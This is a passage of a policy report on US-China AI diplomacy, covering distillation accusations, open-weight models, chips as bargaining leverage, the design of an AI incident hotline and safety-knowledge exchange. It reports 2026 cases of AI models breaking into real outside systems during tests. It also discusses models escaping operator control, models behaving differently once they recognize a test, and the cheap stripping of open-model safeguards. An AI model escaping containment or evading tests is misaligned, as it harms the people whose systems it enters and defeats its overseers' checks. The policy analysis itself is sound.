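The trade truce also ends on January 10 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Any AI promise the presidents make in Miami will be less than a month old when these deadlines arrive. A deeper difficulty is that a cap on training compute would limit the same thing export controls already do, so Chinese officials could easily mistake it for another version of the same policy.

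### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models vary because they measure different things. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Fudan University cites, put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. That figure comes from Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Users often cannot tell which of two good answers came from the stronger model, so the measure probably understates differences on hard tasks. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January that Chinese models were "a matter of months" behind.

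Both estimates predate Mythos, but later evidence also suggests a lag of months. An American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concludes that China can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. But five months is close to six, so the example is better evidence that a lag of that length gives little protection than that the lag has disappeared. It also covers only one kind of ability, and American laboratories may have stronger unreleased models.

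The computing gap is wider and harder to measure. In May 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 percent. The estimate is old, and its dataset covers only a minority of such clusters. Fudan University reports that Chinese-designed chips made up more than 41 percent of AI chip shipments within China in 2025. It also puts private American investment in AI at about 23 times China's. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. He has an interest in saying so, but Chinese companies' continued demand for Nvidia's older chips supports his claim.

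China is therefore much closer to the United States in the capability of its best models than in computing power. Copying may explain part of the difference.

### Copied models and open models

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The technique is common and often legitimate, but American companies forbid competitors to distill their models. On September 8, 2026, twelve days before Bessent proposed incident alerts to China, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of doing so on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies describe shared premium accounts and a gray market of intermediaries that hid where the questions came from, and they judge that the Chinese government was likely aware of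 the campaigns.

The public evidence is too weak to support the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. Anthropic separately attributed campaigns against its models to seven Chinese laboratories, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. China's commerce ministry attributes that progress to basic research and sustained investment. Both explanations can be partly true, since a company needs skilled researchers and a lot of computing power to make good use of copied answers.

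Distillation complicates both narrow and ambitious cooperation. Exchanges on safety testing work best when each side can query the other's models, but American companies now have reason to treat Chinese queries as attempts at copying. Under a binding agreement, two countries that obey the same cap on training compute may still end up with models of different ability if copying lets a company reach a given level with less compute.

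American companies and the US government already keep their most capable models away from China. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which lets organizations use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries by July 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander report that none was Chinese, and that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. They think access could help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but they would leave it off the agenda because it is politically impossible in Washington. The refusal is bad for safety because Chinese banks and hospitals use much of the same software as everyone else, and attackers who get into them may not stop at the border.

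Washington, in turn, worries about who uses China's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. Bessent has said he wants to keep powerful models from non-state actors, yet a criminal can download Zhipu's model today. Removing the model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. No government can recall a model once copies are public, so a joint promise to deny dangerous abilities to terrorists would achieve little unless it also covered what companies may publish.

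The two committee chairs' report, published on November 20, is mostly about a different risk. After a seven-month investigation, the chairs found that American companies were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used them for jobs such as customer assistance and programming. The chairs compare the trend to the spread of Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. They see open release as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent.

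They also report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and treat this as a threat to American companies that rely on those models. But such a restriction might keep the most dangerous models from terrorists, which is what Bessent asked for in May. An American negotiator would have to decide which concern matters more before asking Beijing for anything.

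MacCarthy and Schonander advise against asking China to close its models. They expect China to see any such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry, and they note that the Trump administration's own AI plan encourages open models. Their argument is strong for ordinary models but weaker for models that can write complete cyberattack tools, because both governments have a reason to delay releasing those that has little to do with market share. They favor joint research on making open models harder to misuse, but it would help only if it succeeded before such models spread further.

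Washington has since moved further toward excluding Chinese AI. In October it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI and imposed sanctions on Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets. Beijing has so far not withdrawn from the AI dialogue. Its commerce ministry condemned both measures and, in the same statement, urged Washington to "make good use" of the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

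### Hacking and Taiwan

Cyberattacks are one of the most promising subjects for the talks, but also one of the most awkward. Before the September meeting, the American side planned to raise AI-directed attacks and ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information, according to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites. But the two governments also hack each other, so a government that warns its rival about a newly discovered software flaw may close a route that its own spies are using. It may also reveal how good its models are at finding flaws.

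Open models also make attacks harder to attribute. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese-developed hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Anyone can download an open model, so the tool's origin does not establish who used it. If an American bank were attacked in a similar way, Washington would have to decide within hours whether it was dealing with a criminal, a Chinese intelligence service or a model that had escaped its operator's control. Beijing would have little reason to admit to an intelligence operation, and it might not know about a criminal or an escaped model.

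A dispute over Taiwan could stop the talks altogether. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, while the United States sells it weapons. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei, China suspended talks on climate change and canceled several military meetings. It suspended nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024, also over Taiwan. An incident channel might survive such a dispute if both militaries found it useful. Regular meetings of experts probably would not, and inspections of each other's data centers would be an obvious target for retaliation.

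Taiwan also complicates a binding limit on AI. Military planners in both countries prepare for a war over the island, and many expect AI to affect how such a war would go. They will ask whether a limit would weaken their side in that war, even if it improved safety. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a blockade would cut off much of the world's supply of advanced chips. A country that expected a blockade would want to stockpile chips, and other countries could mistake the stockpile for preparation to break the limit.

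### Keeping the disputes out of the talks

In September, Washington excluded controls on chips and chipmaking equipment from the talks, although Beijing wanted to discuss them most. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, propose excluding them on principle. Each government would share its methods for testing and controlling models because it wants safer models itself, and neither would make its own precautions depend on a concession. Under the same rule, Washington could not use the safety talks to hold back Chinese AI.

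The best argument for keeping AI safety talks separate from disputes over trade and chips is that some cooperation is worth having however bad the rest of the relationship gets. If an AI system got out of control in Shanghai, US officials would want to know that night, even during a fight over tariffs. A channel that depended on progress in trade would be most likely to fail when tension is high and a false alarm is most dangerous. People who disagree about chips also support separation. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter export controls, agrees that the controls should stay out of the safety talks and says that tightening them would not rule out cooperation on safety.

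China's acceptance of the incident channel without any concession on chips supports this view, at least for steps that cost Beijing little.

In practice, neither government has kept the subjects apart. In June 2026 an American interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In November Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, ABC News reported. On the Chinese side, Fudan University describes chips as the most readily verifiable test of both countries' sincerity in the AI dialogue. Through this informal linkage, Washington gave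 up something on trade and enforcement and got no commitment on AI safety in return.

Separation also limits what the talks can achieve. Each government will take only steps it would want to take anyway. That may be enough for a hotline, but a cap on frontier models would require both countries to give up something they want.

### Trading chips for limits

Anyone who wants a cap therefore has to consider offering China something in return. China would be agreeing not to catch up, and chips are the most obvious compensation Washington controls. In one version of the bargain, the Commerce Department would license advanced chips only for Chinese data centers that accepted monitoring, and would release them in batches. Each new batch would depend on evidence that no training run had exceeded the agreed limit. China would gain computing power for hospitals, factories and ordinary AI services.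 The United States would get information about Chinese data centers that it lacks now, and it could respond to a violation by withholding the next batch without ending the agreement.

MacCarthy and Schonander reject trades of this kind, specifically more powerful chips in return for Chinese limits on open models. There are good reasons for caution:

- China is already turning away most of the H200s it could have. It would probably ask for better chips or chipmaking machines, which Washington is least willing to sell.
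- Washington can stop future deliveries but cannot take back chips that it has delivered. If China left the agreement after two years, it would keep the computing power.
- American policy changes too often for Beijing to rely on it. The Biden administration issued a worldwide chip-licensing system in January 2025, the Trump administration refused to enforce it that May, and the Commerce Department formally repealed most of it in November 2026. Congress is considering bills that would let it review chip licences, so a president might be unable to deliver what he had promised.
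- Once safety has a price, each side has a reason to hold back precautions that it would otherwise have taken for free.

China could also use rare earths to demand the chips without accepting any limit on AI. It has already used them to win a truce. If an American negotiator raised the subject of chips, Beijing might offer minerals in exchange, and the deal might leave out the safety terms.

These objections are strongest against a quick trade of chips for a vague promise. They are weaker against a trade for a verified cap, because the cap would limit what China could do with the additional chips while it lasted. But the cap might not last, and if it didn't, the chips would make breakout (a sudden return to forbidden development) easier.

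### Whether export controls help a later agreement

Supporters of export controls can argue that the controls make an agreement more feasible. The controls give Washington something to offer, and they slow China down, which makes it easier for the United States to accept a limit without losing its lead. They also leave fewer chips in China that inspectors would have to find. The November rule requires overseas data centers serving Chinese companies to identify their users, which creates records that a later agreement could draw on.

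The opposing argument is that export controls lead Beijing to see any limit as containment. American officials defend the controls as a way to keep China behind, and McGuire's proposed agreements would place "some constraints" on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that a safety agreement is a form of export control that China is being asked to sign.

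The claim about leverage is true now but will weaken as Chinese factories improve and Washington has less to offer. American controls encourage China to make its own chips, as do Beijing's restrictions on imports. The claim about counting depends on where the chips come from. Chips from Nvidia and TSMC are relatively easy to trace because both companies keep records of what they sell. Chips from Chinese factories are much harder to trace because the only complete records are in China. Controls therefore reduce the total number of chips in China but increase the share that outsiders cannot count.

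Chinese officials' statements offer plenty of support for the containment claim, but their actions support only a weaker version. Controls have not stopped Beijing from agreeing to talks and an alert channel. Nobody has yet tested whether they would stop it from accepting a cap, because Washington has not publicly offered one.

Chip controls give Washington leverage only if Beijing knows what it could do to get them relaxed. Washington has kept chips off the agenda, so it has so far offered no such terms. That is sensible while the two sides are setting up a hotline. But if an American government ever wants a binding limit, it will have to say which controls it would ease, and in return for what, while Chinese companies still want the chips.

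## Setting up a channel for AI incidents

The incident channel is the one part of the September 2026 agreement that both governments could use soon without settling their disputes over chips. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats it as a confidence-building measure because it has no enforcement or verification. But the two governments have agreed only to have a channel. Officials must still decide which incidents to report, who will staff each end, how quickly to send a notice, what it must contain, how the receiver can know it is genuine, and what the receiver may do next.

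The governments have publicly addressed only two of these six decisions, scope and speed, and neither in much detail. Stanciuc reported that the American proposal covered incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent later described it as covering serious incidents involving either country's own models. Bessent also said that notice should be swift but gave no deadline, according to EconoTimes. The governments were still developing the channel in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), and by early December neither had announced that it was open.

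### Lines that worked and lines that went unanswered

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent urgent messages home by commercial telegram. Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled, as quoted in Lawfare, that embassy staff could only pray the messenger would go straight to the Western Union office. That December, an American working paper proposed ways to reduce the risk that accident, miscalculation or failed communication would lead to war, according to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020). The two governments opened a direct line the next year. It carried text, which gave leaders time to read messages carefully before answering.

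The line proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and the US Navy sent aircraft toward it. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the planes were only going to help the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was entering the war. President Jimmy Carter used the line in 1979 to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but Soviet troops stayed for nine years. A hotline can correct a mistaken belief about what the other side is doing, but it does little when the two sides want different things.

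The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing each other and sometimes collided. The two navies agreed on rules, such as not aiming guns at each other's ships to simulate an attack, and on signals for announcing maneuvers. Their officers met every year to review recent incidents. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not end. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The annual reviews are probably most worth copying for AI, because they let specialists complain to each other in private and adjust the rules.

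Washington and Beijing have already set up a presidential phone link in 1998, a defense telephone link in 2008 and a cybercrime hotline in 2016, according to Freeman and McFarland's *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026). These lines have often failed in a crisis. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island, killing the Chinese pilot, and the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defense minister refused a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. His ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for an exchange.

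Freeman and McFarland attribute the silence partly to Chinese leaders' belief that crisis lines encourage the United States to take risks near China, much as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which quick reassurance would waste. Officials below the top leadership have little authority to speak to a foreign government and could face charges of foreign influence for trying. So nobody answers until the leadership has settled on a position, which can take days.

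The defense link did work in the fall of 2020. Beijing feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the election, and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the link to reassure his Chinese counterpart. China took that call because it thought it was in danger, whereas in 2023 its own conduct was at issue. If this pattern holds for AI, Beijing will accept warnings about American accidents but stay silent about Chinese ones, which Washington most needs to hear about.

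The most detailed design available for a channel is a provisional one in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Beijing does at least take AI accidents seriously. Elmgren and Koh point out that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The plan is good evidence that China wants to receive warnings, but much weaker evidence that it will send them.

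### Which incidents to report

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The worldwide spread of stolen model weights (a model's trained parameters) would count, but a slow decline in a model's performance would not. Elmgren and Koh would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels.

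This definition depends on how much harm an event does, which is often not known until last. In 2026, several American models broke into real outside systems during testing. None of the publicly described cases led to a large-scale emergency response, so under this definition they probably would not have been reported through the channel. Yet a government could easily mistake such an intrusion for an attack.

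It would be safer to base the first notice on the type of event rather than its severity. A government would send one if a model had entered a system in the other country without permission, if someone had stolen a frontier model's weights, or if a developer could no longer stop a running model. Officials could assess the severity in a later message. Governments would also need to be able to ask about an intrusion before they knew whether it was hostile, because the victim of an accident usually cannot tell that it was one.

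If a low threshold means officials receive notices every day, they will stop reading them closely. To deal with this, Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers of use, drawing on distinctions the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Routine notices could then go between technical staff, and only the most serious would reach ministers.

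Bessent's description also leaves out some important incidents, because each government would report only on its own models. If someone attacked an American bank with an open-weight Chinese model, as in the South Korean break-ins, the two governments might each decide the incident was not theirs to report. A better rule would require whichever government learns of a serious AI incident that threatens the other to warn it, no matter who built the model.

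### Who answers, and how fast

Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchange routine notices around the clock as short, formatted messages. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that people often suggest these centers as a model for AI.

Elmgren and Koh would build on that experience. The State Department, which runs the US center, would lead for the United States, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests models by agreement with their developers. The Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, on the Chinese side. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military contacts.

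Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a dedicated military hotline instead, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, the other country would mistake the response for an attack, and the exchange would escalate before people could intervene. That is a good reason to involve the armed forces, but civilians will have most of the facts about an AI accident. A civilian office would work better, as long as it could reach its own country's military commanders within minutes.

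Governments have failed before to pass a notice on to the people who needed it. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about the launch of a research rocket, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who activated his nuclear briefcase.

AI poses a difficulty the nuclear centers did not have. A government knows when it is about to launch its own missile, but private companies develop frontier models and may be the only ones who know that something has gone wrong. Al-Sayed notes that some of the 2026 break-ins became known only because the companies reported them. California's frontier AI law gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Washington could not reliably warn Beijing within hours unless it required its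 companies to report sooner than that. Such a rule would go beyond the voluntary approach the administration prefers, though it would not limit what companies may build.

The existing defense link is too slow for AI incidents because a call requires 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh. In a fast cyberattack, a government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival was responsible, and nobody can produce a verified account of an accident in that time. The first notice should therefore contain very little detail. Jiang suggests that a government could describe an AI operation as accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. "Still under investigation" is especially useful because an official can honestly send it while knowing almost nothing. But duty officers on both sides would need standing permission to send and acknowledge such messages without asking a minister.

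### What a notice contains and how the receiver can trust it

Elmgren and Koh suggest building a standard form from existing ones, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's common reporting framework. They would limit the channel to technical facts and keep out intelligence and arguments about blame. A short first form could list the time the incident began, the network addresses involved, whether the developer has stopped the model, and how to reach the officer on duty.

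Deciding what to share about how the model got in is harder. The victim needs to know which flaw to fix, but a description of the flaw could also help the victim's own hackers break into other systems. The sender might explain the repair and leave out the method of attack, though a skilled reader can often work out the attack from the repair. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. That is sensible for routine notices but may be too little for a hospital trying to recover its records.

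The receiver also has to know that a message came from the other government. AI can now imitate a familiar voice, which is one more reason to use text. The 1963 line offers a simple method of authentication. Each government delivered tapes of random encryption keys through its embassy in the other's capital, and operators used each key only once. Neither country had to reveal its own ciphers. Operators also sent regular test messages to check that the line worked.

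Authentication establishes who sent a message, but the message may still be false. The receiver would have to check it against its own network records, so precise times and addresses would be more useful than assurances of good intent.

For the reply, Freeman and McFarland pass on a suggestion from Christian Ruhl, an expert on global risks, for a text line that would let an official acknowledge a message without formally answering it. This suits the Chinese system well because a junior officer could confirm receipt without committing the leadership to anything. The governments would then have to agree whether the receiver may publish the notice or use it to claim compensation. Neither government will give up its right to retaliate, but each could promise to ask a question through the channel before striking back, unless the attack was still doing damage.

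### An American model in a Chinese hospital

The channel would most likely be used for incidents like the 2026 intrusions. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September, Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed intrusions by their own models. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

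Suppose the next such model enters a hospital network in Chengdu. At two in the morning, staff lose access to patient records, and a technician finds an unknown administrator account and traffic from a rented server in the United States. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require operators to report serious cyber incidents within one hour for critical infrastructure and four hours for most other networks, so the regulator soon knows. To officials in Beijing, it could be criminals seeking a ransom, an American intelligence operation, or an accident. The server's location does not help much, because anyone can rent one there.

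In California, where it is still the previous morning, an engineer notices that a model under test has been communicating with a machine outside the test network. The company stops the test and calls CAISI, and the State Department's duty officer sends the first notice. It says that an American company's model has entered a system that appears to be in China, that the company has stopped the model, and that the cause is under investigation. It lists the addresses and times, and asks China to hold off on any automated countermeasures against those addresses.

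The Chinese duty officer acknowledges the message within minutes. Technicians in Chengdu find that the addresses match and that the traffic began at the stated time and ended when the company says it stopped the test. This supports the American account but does not prove it, since an intelligence agency that feared exposure could also stop and claim an accident. The list of addresses is stronger evidence, because a spy agency would be reluctant to give Chinese investigators something they could use to look for the same intruder elsewhere in the country. By the afternoon Beijing can reply that it has received the notice and is restoring the hospital's records, ask the company to preserve its logs, and reserve the right to complain.

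The outcome is much worse if the company notices nothing. According to Al-Sayed, some of the 2026 breaches were discovered only months later. In such a case, the first message would be a question from Beijing, and the American duty officer would have to ask every frontier developer whether it recognized the addresses. If none did, the officer could truthfully reply that the United States knew of no accident involving an American model. But that reply would be equally true if criminals or American spies had broken in. So although the channel can confirm an accident, it cannot rule out espionage, and Beijing would still have to decide how to respond.

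### A discovery that one government may want to keep

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported that Washington briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the weaknesses were real and affected algorithms now in use. No similar briefing to Beijing has become public.

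No model had malfunctioned or entered anyone's system, so the discovery falls outside Elmgren and Koh's definition of an incident. It could still matter more to China than a break-in at one hospital, because Chinese companies use many of the same international standards. But a government that can read its rival's encrypted messages has a strong motive to keep that secret. Beijing would have the same motive if a Chinese laboratory made the discovery first.

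One reason to warn a rival is that secrecy may not last. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Another is that a government might act rashly if it suddenly suspected that its military communications could be read. But whoever received the details could use them as a weapon, so American officials are unlikely to send them to Beijing.

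A warning can be useful without the details. The companies said that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which are designed to resist attack by quantum computers, so any Chinese bank that reads the statement knows what to switch to. The channel could have carried the same advice a few days earlier, but the public announcement gave Beijing most of the benefit. Leaving such discoveries out of the channel is reasonable as long as someone publishes a similar warning. A voluntary channel will not help if a government keeps a discovery entirely to itself.

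The announcement also matters for how to build the channel. Much of the encryption used on the internet depends on mathematical problems that an AI model might learn to solve, but encryption with keys that couriers deliver by hand and operators use only once does not.

### Silence, false alarms, spying and blame

Many earlier calls went unanswered, and two groups of experts have proposed remedies. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before they face an emergency. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a structure for these talks, with regular meetings at which officials and industry representatives would agree on definitions, share information, set notification procedures and review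 past incidents.

Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. Its record is mixed. It was in force when the two aircraft collided in 2001, and China canceled its meetings, along with others, over Taiwan in 2022. Regular contact would help officials recognize and understand a notice more quickly, but only while the meetings continued.

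Limiting the channel to dangers that neither side wants may help more. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe discussing loss of control with Chinese counterparts on a visit to China shortly before the May summit. A government gains little by keeping quiet about an escaped model if the model may attack that government's own networks next.

Christopher LaRoche is more concerned about misread incidents. According to EconoTimes, he argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Officials could start working on shared criteria now by comparing which of the public 2026 cases each side would have reported. Agreed criteria would reduce false alarms and missed incidents, but they would not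 stop a government from hiding an incident it had recognized.

Intelligence agencies will study whatever the channel carries. A notice reveals something about a model's abilities, and a question about an intrusion shows that the victim has detected it. A government could also ask about invented incidents to see how its rival investigates them. A short, fixed form limits these leaks, but a notice with no intelligence value would probably also be useless to those it is meant to help, such as a hospital.

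Companies may delay reporting an incident because they fear lawsuits, and officials in either country may delay because they fear punishment for bringing bad news. The governments could agree in advance that a notice is not an admission of fault and that neither will publish it for a set period. Al-Sayed objects that a channel between states can hide the failures of the companies responsible. That objection is sound, so the promise of confidentiality should apply only between the two governments, leaving each free to investigate and penalize its own developers.

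Elmgren and Koh want a channel that could later handle more tasks or include more countries, but US opposition to global rules may keep it small.

The two governments could begin testing a line before they settle any of this. Each would name a duty office, and the two offices would exchange a test message every day and acknowledge it within ten minutes. If Beijing stopped answering during a quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs, Washington would learn of it from a missed test. Washington could then try other channels before an accident happened, such as its embassy or the scholars and retired officers whose unofficial contacts helped calm Beijing in 2020.

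## Exchanging safety knowledge without giving away capability

An alert helps only after something has gone wrong. Knowing how to test and contain a model could prevent some accidents, and Bessent expects the two countries to exchange such knowledge in the dialogue. But the same knowledge can help a rival build stronger models or find weaknesses in one's own defenses.

The United States faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s it shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized detonation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) argues that sharing was possible because both countries clearly gained from preventing an accident and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Methods for making AI safe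 are often harder to separate from methods for making it more capable.

### The Carnegie, Brookings and RAND proposals

The term "safety in parallel" comes from *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Sheehan thinks that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now, and that they are not the most urgent need. Nobody yet knows how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful, so it matters more that both countries get better at building AI safely than that they do the same things. Each would act for its own security, whatever the other did.

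Contact would still let each country learn methods that make its own models safer and find out what precautions the other takes. Leaders who know nothing about their rival's precautions will assume it takes none, and will feel more pressure to race.

Sheehan does not ask either government to trust the other. Americans cannot rely on Chinese officials' word that they take a risk very seriously, but a long technical conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about it. That is plausible, but such a conversation shows only what the people in the room understand. A company in Hangzhou may release a model without testing for loss of control even if a professor in Beijing knows a great deal about the problem.

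MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's idea of parallel action and propose that technical experts from government agencies meet regularly to discuss a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. The experts would compare ways of testing for these dangers before release and of reducing them. The two governments would not aim for a treaty "or even shared norms." They might eventually discuss red lines, but only after the talks had restored some trust.

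MacCarthy and Schonander suggest the November 2024 nuclear statement as a model for any understanding that does emerge. Each government wanted, for its own reasons, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, so the diplomats negotiated only when and where to say so.

RAND, an American research institute, treats the question as contingency planning. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), a discussion page for a RAND paper from May, gives the paper's premise that keeping the option of engaging China later serves American interests. An earlier RAND commentary, *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), explains why keeping that option might require contact now. American and Soviet experts already had a record of engagement when Washington shared its nuclear locks. Without such a record, sharing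 them with China and Pakistan was harder, even though other circumstances favored it.

The proposals differ on how technical the talks should be. RAND considers it safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute. Sheehan and the Brookings proposal would put technical exchange at the center, although Sheehan would fall back on general approaches to testing if the details proved too risky.

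They also disagree about where the talks should lead. MacCarthy and Schonander want the forum to remain non-regulatory even if other countries join. RAND treats contact as preparation for cooperation that Washington may or may not want. Sheehan would regard a binding agreement as a bonus, and he concedes that safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient," in which case both countries would have to adapt quickly. He does not say how they would know it had failed. That is a serious gap if the danger is loss of control, because the clearest sign of failure might be a catastrophe.

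### A test for what to share

Sheehan's rule of thumb is that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should want even their adversaries to use it. The principle is sound, but nobody can measure safety or capability that precisely, and the rule leaves out what a country reveals about itself by sharing a technique.

Bucknall and colleagues examine the risks that cooperation on safety research might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They do not assess the benefits, so a topic could do well in their analysis because it is harmless, even if it is of little use.

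A negotiator can combine these ideas by asking how much each item would improve the other side's safety, how much capability it would leak, and what it would reveal about weaknesses at home. The negotiator should count only what the rival would not soon learn anyway. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same things as Americans, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. That lead has been shrinking. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October 2026 that the top Chinese models were about 3 percent behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year.

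Better safety can also change how a rival behaves. American officials decided against giving Pakistan nuclear locks partly because they feared Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND warns that China might similarly put a somewhat safer but still unreliable AI system into military use. This risk is a good reason to be careful with methods that make military systems more dependable, but a weak reason to withhold methods for detecting whether a commercial model can help someone make a pathogen.

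The ratings below are rough judgments based on these considerations.

| Item | Safety gained | Capability leaked | Weakness revealed | What to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | High | Low for test design; high for questions and prompting techniques | Low, except in cybersecurity | How to design tests and isolate the model |
| Biological safeguards | High for models that run only on the developer's servers; low for open-weight models | Low for the general design; high for dangerous examples | High if it includes ways around the safeguards | How filters work and how to measure their failures |
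| Security of model weights | Low while most leading Chinese models are open | Low | High for actual defenses | Common standards |
| Reports of past incidents | Moderate | Low | Low once the developer has fixed the flaw | Causes and repairs |
| Interpretability | Uncertain | Moderate | Low | Published research |

**Evaluation methods.** Bessent put testing first among the exchanges he expected, but Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations harder to cooperate on than shared protocols, mostly because a few parts of the work are sensitive. To find out the worst a model could do, testers use techniques that draw out its best performance, and these techniques can also make the model more useful. Telling a model to "think step by step," for instance, greatly improved its results on many tasks. The test questions are sensitive too, because a developer could use a test of hacking ability to train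 a model to hack.

Test design is much safer to share. According to China Daily, Sheehan suggested at a Brookings event in October discussing how to test models that may behave differently once they recognize a test, and how to build "sandboxes," closed environments that models cannot escape. A checklist for isolating tests from the internet could keep a Chinese laboratory from repeating the American break-ins of 2026, perhaps at an American hospital, without making any model more capable.

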